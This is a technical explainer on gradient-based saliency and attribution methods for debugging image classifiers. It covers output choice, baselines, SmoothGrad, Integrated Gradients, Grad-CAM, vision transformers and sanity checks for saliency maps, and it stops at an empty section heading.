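# Gradient-based input visualisation for debugging a trained classifier: what it can and cannot show

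## What input gradients are and what a practitioner wants from them

Gradient-based input visualisation is a way of inspecting a trained neural network by computing how its output responds to small changes in its input and drawing the result as a picture. People use it mostly on image classifiers, which label photographs as, say, "cat" or "automobile". Such a network can hold millions of weights, the numbers set by training, and reading them one by one explains very little. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes drafted with an AI model, distinguishes between getting the right answer and getting it for the right reason. A practitioner who doubts the reason wants to see which parts of the image the output depends on.

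The pictures are easy to make and often look convincing, but it is hard to tell whether a pattern in them reflects something the network has learned or comes from the method, the network's architecture or the viewer's expectations.

### From pixels to scores

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. A classifier is a function that turns this list, $x$, into one raw score per class. The raw score for class $c$ is its logit, $z_c$. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

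$$P_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common choice is $L = -\log P_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. It can also go one step further back, to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. The result is an input gradient, the derivative of one chosen output with respect to each input value.

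A classifier with four grey input pixels, two classes, and no layers beyond a weighted sum is a small enough example to work through by hand.

| Pixel | Value | Weight for "cat" (also the gradient of the cat logit) | Weight for "car" | Gradient of the cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cat logit is 3 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.5. The car logit, computed the same way, is 2.5, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the cat logit is (3, −1, 2, 0), which lists how sensitive the logit is to each pixel. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises the cat logit by 0.3, while brightening pixel 2 by the same amount lowers it by 0.1. Pixel 4 has no effect on the cat logit, even though it is fairly bright.

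Increasing pixel 3 raises both logits equally, so the cat logit is sensitive to it but the cat probability is not. Two people who differentiate different outputs of the same network will therefore get different pictures, even if neither makes a mistake. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which depends on the pixel values, whereas the gradient with respect to the pixels depends on the weights. If the correct label is "cat", the derivative of the loss with respect to the four cat weights is −0.27 times the pixel values, or about (−0.27, −0.13, −0.13, −0.22).

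When the output is a curved function of the input, these sensitivities are accurate only for small changes. According to the table, brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 should raise the cat probability to 0.770, and recalculating gives 0.769. For a larger change, switching pixel 2 off entirely, the straight-line estimate is 0.93 but the true value is 0.88. A deep network is far more curved than this. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justify using the gradient for such a network on the grounds that, near a particular image $x_0$, the logit is approximately a weighted sum, $z_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the input gradient at $x_0$. In a deep network $w$ generally changes from one image to the next, unlike in the four-pixel classifier, where it is the same for every image.

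### Two kinds of picture and where they came from

A gradient map, also commonly called a saliency map, is the input gradient for one image, arranged on the image's pixel grid. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel, so bright spots mark pixels where a small change would move the score most. Gradient maps are a type of attribution method, which gives each input value a score for its part in a prediction. Many attribution methods are variants that average the raw gradient or multiply it by another quantity.

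Input optimisation, also called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, starts with a blank or random image. The practitioner computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats until the output is high. The output can be a class logit or the activation of any single unit inside the network.

Optimised images came slightly earlier. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used them to study what units deep inside a network respond to. A first-layer unit's total input is a weighted sum of pixels, so the pattern of a given overall size that maximises it is proportional to the unit's weights. For deeper units, they started from random pixels and repeatedly followed the gradient to increase the unit's activation, rescaling the image after each step. They tried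 nine random starts and were surprised that most ended in roughly the same pattern. The networks were trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel natural image patches, so the finding may not carry over to a modern classifier.

The use of the gradient to explain a single decision dates from December of the same year. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of the class probability at one data point. Their examples included iris flowers, handwritten digits and molecules from drug discovery, and they did not use photographs or deep networks. They objected that existing tools ranked the inputs for a whole dataset at once. In the iris data, for example, one species has a smaller petal area than *Iris versicolor* and another has a larger one, so the explanation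 vectors for the two have to point in opposite directions, and a single average could cancel them out.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues produced both optimised images and gradient maps for a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To make the optimised images, they maximised $z_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, where the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. They used the logit $z_c$ rather than the probability because an image can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. They also had some evidence that gradient maps highlight the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public localisation contest and scored a 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, with a network trained without any boxes.

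*Inceptionism*, a Google post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), made the method more widely known. They grew a banana out of random noise, and noted that this worked poorly until they forced the image to have natural statistics, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, which turned clouds into birds. Two weeks later they released the code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its lasting name. Their most useful result for debugging was that images optimised for "dumbbell" came out with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without one. This was a reasonable suspicion, but they reported no test on photographs of bare dumbbells. Images optimised for a class and amplified photographs are both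 still standard teaching, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) give recipes for each in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture from January.

### Standard and adversarially trained networks

How these pictures look depends heavily on how the network was trained. A standard network learns from the training images as they are. An adversarially trained network learns from the worst small alteration of each image, and so learns to keep its answer when someone tampers slightly with the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

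$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the alteration and $S$ for the set of allowed alterations, such as those that change no pixel value by more than 4 steps out of 255. The inner part searches for the most damaging $\delta$ by stepping along the sign of the loss's input gradient and bringing $\delta$ back into $S$ whenever it leaves. The outer part then trains the weights on the altered image. This kind of training therefore uses input gradients, which can also be used to inspect the trained model.

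In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks, applying only scaling and clipping. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features a person would notice. With the full training sets, however, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary images than the standard ones. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe the same difference in optimised images. Changing an image to raise a class score usually gives a grainy copy of the starting image in a standard network, but something that resembles the class in a robust one.

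Two papers from autumn 2026 give reasons for caution about Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that adversarially trained networks see as people do. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives the clean look of these networks' gradient maps from the training objective. When the limit on perturbations applies to each pixel separately, adversarial training acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute input gradients. Such penalties are known to drive many values towards zero, so the maps may look clean partly because of the penalty. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares models with people directly, using natural-looking images generated to make models' classifications disagree, and concludes that robust models do not necessarily categorise images as people do.

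### Three questions in one picture

A practitioner looking at a gradient picture may want to know how the output changes near the given input, what information the network has learned to use, or whether the network is faulty. People often confuse these questions, but answering each requires different evidence.

How the output changes nearby is what the gradient measures, by definition. No further argument is necessary, provided "nearby" means very near.

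Finding out what a network has learned to use requires looking at its behaviour over many images and over larger changes to the input. A feature here is a property of the input that carries information about the class and that the output depends on. An artefact is a pattern in the picture that comes from the method or the architecture rather than from information the network uses. A gradient can be zero even when the output depends on the input, a problem called saturation that the chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes. For example, a unit computing $\max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and both derivatives there are 0, but it outputs 1 when both inputs are 0. A gradient can also be correct at one point and still differ from the pattern over the whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise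 points inside a triangle. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the edges the decision depends almost entirely on one of them.

Judging whether a network is faulty requires a view of what it ought to be using, which a gradient doesn't provide. Birchfield's notes describe training a network to tell cats from automobiles on 300 small photographs of each, after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every automobile photograph. The square is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones. A network trained without the square scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively. A practitioner whose test images came from the same contaminated source as the training images would have chosen the first network,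 despite its lower accuracy on clean images.

The gradient map's brightest pixel fell inside the square's location on 96% of marked images. It also fell there on 56% of clean images, where the corner held nothing unusual. A large gradient in an unmarked corner is what one would expect if painting something there would change the score, because the map measures sensitivity to pixel changes rather than recording what is in the picture. A person still had to judge that the corner should not determine whether an image is classified as a car. The percentages come from one network per condition, with a shortcut whose position was known beforehand, so they are an illustration rather than a reliable detection rate.

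### Where a fault can enter

A classifier can be faulty in several ways that call for different repairs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. They sort bugs by where the contamination enters the pipeline.

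A fault can come from the training data. If every bird in the collection appears against a blue sky, the network can learn to classify blue sky as a bird. The code runs properly and the loss falls as it should. A gradient map that highlights the sky would accurately show what the network learned, and the fix is to change the data.

The model itself can be damaged. For example, a programming error might reset some of the weights to their random starting values after training, erasing what that part of the network had learned.

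The fault can also be in the test-time input, even when the training data and weights are sound. The new images may come from a different setting, or the software may prepare them differently. Birchfield describes a mistake that is easy to make with OpenCV, a widely used vision library. It loads images with the colour channels in the order blue, green, red, while most other Python tools expect red, green, blue. If a network is trained on one order and given the other, red and blue are swapped in its input, and an orange appears bluish.

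The source of a fault limits which pictures can expose it. A gradient map depends on both the weights and the photograph, so either could make the map look odd. An image optimised from noise depends on the weights and the procedure's settings but not on any test photograph, so it cannot reveal that colour channels were swapped at test time. Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on examples of each kind of fault and found that methods able to expose a misleading background could not reliably identify wrongly labelled training images.

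## Computing a gradient map and choosing its settings

A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) gives this low computational demand as the reason gradient methods remain useful for quick inspection and debugging. The practitioner still has to choose which output to differentiate, whether to keep the sign, how to merge the colour channels, how to scale the result for display, and whether to use the raw gradient or a variant. Software libraries set defaults for all of these, so two libraries can produce different pictures of the same network.

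### Which output to differentiate

For class $c$, one can differentiate the logit $z_c$, the probability $P_c$, its logarithm, or the difference between $z_c$ and another class's logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses logits in its original description but probabilities in some implementations. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, still described the logit as the more common choice, although they used log-probabilities themselves.

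A single logit does not go flat merely because the network is confident, which is a real advantage. It is a risky target all the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(z_c)}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp(z_k)} = P_c$$

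Adding the same differentiable function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of an individual logit means nothing on its own.

A classifier of two-pixel images might have two classes with logits $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1$. The gradient of $z_1$ is (2, 1), so pixel 1 looks twice as important as pixel 2. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits changes $z_1$ to $2x_1 + 6x_2$ and its gradient to (2, 6), so pixel 2 looks three times as important as pixel 1. The two networks still give the same probabilities for every image, because $z_1 - z_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$ in both, with gradient (1, 1).

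Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same thing to a real classifier, VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same, but its logit-based Grad-CAM maps moved to the top-left corner of the picture, even when the soccer ball or dog was somewhere else. The maps based on probabilities did not change.

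More training would not remove the added term. The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the term is zero. Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training might produce a shared term like this by accident, but they added theirs by hand, so their experiment does not show how often this happens. Logit gradients of ordinary networks look more orderly than one would expect from this argument. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what each class's images look like.

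The gradient of the probability avoids the problem, as the chain rule shows:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

Only differences between logit gradients appear, so $\nabla g$ cancels, and each rival class is weighted by its probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM. In its example, a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the logit-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability-based map did not because it subtracts the boxer's map.

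Probability-based maps can fail when the network is nearly certain, because every rival $P_k$ in the formula is then close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. Cai shows a photograph that ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit-based map highlighted the animal, but the probability-based map did not.

For a single image, taking the logarithm of the probability only rescales its gradient, since $\nabla \log P_c = \nabla P_c / P_c$, so the two maps look identical once scaled for display. This is consistent with what Lerma and Lucas saw when they tried both in Grad-CAM. The logarithm does help when $P_c$ is tiny, and it matters for methods that add up gradients from several images, because $P_c$ differs between them. A logit difference such as $z_c - z_k$ cancels the shared term, and its gradient doesn't fade with confidence, but it requires choosing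 a class $k$. The runner-up is the obvious candidate. Cai proposes differentiating $z_c + \log P_c$, which prevents the fading but reintroduces the shared term through the raw logit $z_c$.

The practical importance of this is less clear. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured it by stamping a pattern on some of the training images and changing those images' labels, so that the pattern controlled the networks' predictions. They then measured how much of the pattern each map highlighted. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, described below, located the pattern better with logits, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. The gap shrank as the number of classes grew.

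Lerma and Lucas advise nearly the opposite. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because gradients of the probability fade when the prediction is confident, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients. Their advice rests on derivations and a few example maps. Yang and colleagues took measurements on three datasets, but only for planted patterns. Neither justifies a fixed rule. It takes little extra work to draw the map twice, once for the class's logit and once for the difference between that logit and the runner-up's. Where the two maps differ, the logit map contains something that doesn't affect the choice between those two classes.

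### Sign, colour channels and display

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) argue in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign of each derivative depends on the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues later measured how well three gradient-based methods found a planted pattern, and all three did better with absolute values.

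The sign is worth keeping when the scores are meant to sum to a particular quantity. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew signed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, a difference that absolute values would have hidden by making both regions bright. They inferred from this difference that the network was relying on the lesion boundary.

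A colour pixel has three derivatives, but the map shows only one value per pixel, so they must be combined. For example, one pixel might have derivatives of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 for red, green and blue, and another might have 0.4 for all three. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which ranks the first pixel higher, 0.5 to 0.4. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, sums the absolute values, which reverses the order, 1.0 to 1.2. Summing the signed values gives 0 and 1.2, so the first pixel disappears from the map.

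The largest absolute value measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the pixel's most influential channel. The sum of absolute values measures the most the output can change when each channel can shift up or down by the same small amount. The signed sum measures the response to making the pixel lighter or darker, so it misses pixels where only the hue matters.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the largest value sets the top of the brightness scale, the map can come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which they found sufficient. Most software also stretches each map to fill the full brightness range, so a map whose values are a million times smaller than another's looks just as vivid. The brightness of two maps can be compared only if they share a scale, so it is sensible to note the largest raw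 value next to each map.

Some tools darken the photograph wherever the score is low. The sharp outlines in the resulting image come from the photograph, so they can make a blurry map look more detailed than it is.

### Averaging and multiplying

Raw gradient maps of standard networks look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over distances too small to matter. They changed an image by an amount no person could see and followed the derivatives at one pixel along the way. These swung widely, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

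$$M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla z_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The SmoothGrad paper recommends adding noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. A related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients across the copies instead of their mean.

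The evidence for SmoothGrad was that its maps looked more coherent on a random sample of 200 images. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case averaging removes real information. Adding noise can also push a pixel that is already near black or white outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid inputs.

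Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$M_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to measure each input's contribution rather than the output's sensitivity to it. In a weighted sum, each input adds exactly its weight times its value to the total. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, for a deep network built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, \text{input})$, the products add up to the output if the network has no bias terms, the constants added inside each unit. Practical networks do have biases, and the map omits their contribution. Also, if black is coded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

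### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The methods above rely on gradients at or near the image, so saturation can defeat them. The usual example has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, entirely because of $x$, but the gradient and gradient times input are both 0.

In an example from the Google blog post, a real network labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The gradient-times-input scores added up to only 0.000046 and highlighted water below a bridge. The post attributes this to the flatness of the network's output near the photograph. Some of that flatness comes from softmax, because the other 999 classes shared a probability of 0.000039, which is enough to make the gradient tiny by the formula for $\nabla P_c$.

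Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user picks a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and the method collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the chosen output. For the one-input example with baseline 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they recommend checking the sum of the scores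 against $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding points if it is off. For the fireboat, the probability had levelled off by a fifth of the image's full brightness, so nearly all the useful gradient came from very dark copies of the photograph.

Integrated Gradients scores account for the whole output, but they depend on how the network treats images quite unlike the one being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can in general be complete and also depend only on the network's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. They illustrate the conflict with a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the two inputs scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). It therefore ranks the second input higher at (1.5, 1.5), although the function is three times as sensitive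 to the first input at both points. Both rankings are correct, because Integrated Gradients reflects the function's behaviour along the whole path from zero, while the sensitivity describes only the point itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples, and proves uniqueness under different sets of conditions. None of these proofs establishes which baseline to use.

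### How the baseline changes the answer

The one-input function shows how much depends on that choice. All the scores below are for $x = 2$.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$, many copies | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output near zero. A black image or an image of pure noise usually qualifies. But any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, so a black baseline hides black objects, just as gradient times input does.

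Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) devised a test for this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To compensate for this shift $m$, they changed only the first-layer biases, from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, where $w$ is a unit's weights. The two networks therefore have the same weights, the same gradients and the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both.

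Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients gave the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but not when it was all zeros. A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the first network computes $3x$ and the second computes $3x + 3$, and the pixel is 0.8 in the first coding and −0.2 in the second. Both outputs are 2.4. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero both give 2.4 for the first network and −0.6 for the second. Black is 0 in the first coding and −1 in the second, so Integrated Gradients from black gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for both networks.

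Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a picture of a checkered box instead of a constant grey. Every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the maps. The test is harsh because a uniform baseline no longer represents a black image once the data have been shifted this way. If they had shifted the baseline by the same picture, $x - x'$ would have been unchanged and the maps would have matched those for the unshifted data.

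Standard preprocessing subtracts the training set's average colour from each image, so an all-zero input represents a flat mid-tone image, not a black one. A black baseline therefore requires putting a black image through the same preprocessing as the photographs. It also helps to compute the map with two or three baselines and distrust any pattern that appears with only one.

### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

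Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, one per filter, each recording where in the image that filter responded. Writing $A^k$ for the $k$-th grid and $Z$ for its number of cells, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid and uses the average as a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

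Grad-CAM is meant to show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, with less speckle than a pixel map. In many networks the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The finished picture looks smooth because the grid has been enlarged. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over the grid, which discards where it was large. HiResCAM, a variant, keeps that information by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell before summing. Cai notes that the two methods agree when the layer feeds straight into a global average, as the last convolutional layer of many networks does. A pixel-level method is better for finding a shortcut smaller than a cell. In tests by Yang and colleagues, gradient and integration methods generally beat Grad-CAM at finding the planted pattern.

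Guided backpropagation goes all the way to the pixels but changes the rule for passing the signal back. Let $h$ be the input to a ReLU unit and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $h > 0$. Guided backpropagation also requires $R$ to be positive:

$$R_{\text{passed}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } h > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

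Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only evidence in favour of the output. Its maps are very sharp, but they are no longer gradients. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units with a weight of 1 each, and the score's derivative is +2 with respect to the first unit and −3 with respect to the second. The true derivative for the pixel is −1, but guided backpropagation discards the −3 and returns +2. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, but the worst at telling apart two objects in one photograph. Scrambling the network's weights also barely changes the maps, which is reason enough not to use the method for debugging.

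### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017 and were designed for convolutional networks, but many current classifiers are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They then combine information across tokens through attention, which computes new weights for each image that determine how much each token draws from every other. Many vision transformers add an extra token, called the class token, and the last layer computes the logits from it.

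Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on vision transformers without change, because they require only a derivative with respect to the pixels. Guided backpropagation is defined for ReLU, but vision transformers normally use a smooth activation function instead. Grad-CAM needs a spatial grid, so *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) arranges the patch tokens from the final block in their original positions, 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel image, and leaves out the class token. If the logits depend only on the class token, however, the patch tokens leaving the final block cannot affect them, and the gradient with respect to those tokens is zero. The practitioner then has to read the tokens before the last attention step.

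Transformers also offer their attention weights as raw material. Attention rollout multiplies them through the layers:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Here $A_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its attention heads, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the connections that carry each token forward unchanged. The class token's row of the final matrix becomes the map. The formula doesn't include the class, so rollout produces the same map whether the user asks about the cat or the dog. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, describes versions that fix this by including class gradients in the calculation.

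Newer methods also restore the sign. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which marks patches that count against a class as well as those that support it. The test deletes patches one at a time, once from least to most important and once from most to least, and measures the gap between the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.38 and attention rollout 0.27. Patch-level maps need enlarging before they can be laid over a photograph. *DAVE* (2026) enlarges them by interpolation when comparing methods, and any detail finer than a patch in the enlarged map comes from the interpolation.

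Experience with convolutional networks is a poor guide to which method will work on transformers. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks in August 2026 and found that the rankings did not carry over reliably. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored best at landing inside the box around an object on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which takes less compute. A stricter test against the object's exact outline showed that much of their lead came from the box being a lenient target. Attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects badly, and the team could not compute it on six of the seven transformer variants. Transformers that restrict attention to local windows can leave marks in a gradient map along the window edges. The architecture causes these marks, but they are easy to mistake for a feature.

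Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with a larger learning rate made gradient maps less sensitive to small changes in the image, but often did not do the same for maps built from standard attention weights. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no existing method reliable on every family of vision transformer. Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used score for judging such maps, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed, so a high rank on that score is no reason to prefer a method.

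## Checking that the map depends on the trained network

A map that helps to debug a network has to change when the network does. If replacing every trained weight with a random number leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot have shown anything the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the training labels. Some of them later wrote the study of debugging tests described above.

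### Randomising the weights and the labels

The weight check starts with the trained network's map for one image and one class. The tester resets the top layer, which outputs the logits, to random starting values, recomputes the map, and measures how similar it is to the original. The tester then resets the next layer down as well and repeats the comparison, continuing until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also tried resetting one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, and got much the same results.

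The experiments on photographs used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose five best guesses include the right class 93.9% of the time, and reset it in 17 blocks. The experiments on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing used two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one fully connected.

They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the two rankings. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images, and a measure based on the direction of local edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3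 is far above chance.

For the label check, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that they are unrelated to the pictures, and trains a second network with the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. They then compared this network's maps with those of a normally trained network, using the digits and the clothing but not ImageNet.

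Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several more blocks were randomized, and the unsigned correlation and SSIM reflected this resemblance to the original map. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst judging by eye alone could conceivably mistake an Integrated Gradients map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

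The result for guided backpropagation needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. When they randomised the top layers of VGG-16, another ImageNet network, and some of the convolutional layers beneath, the SSIM still stayed close to 1. Guided backpropagation therefore does fail the check for the upper layers, but not for every weight in the network.

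### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

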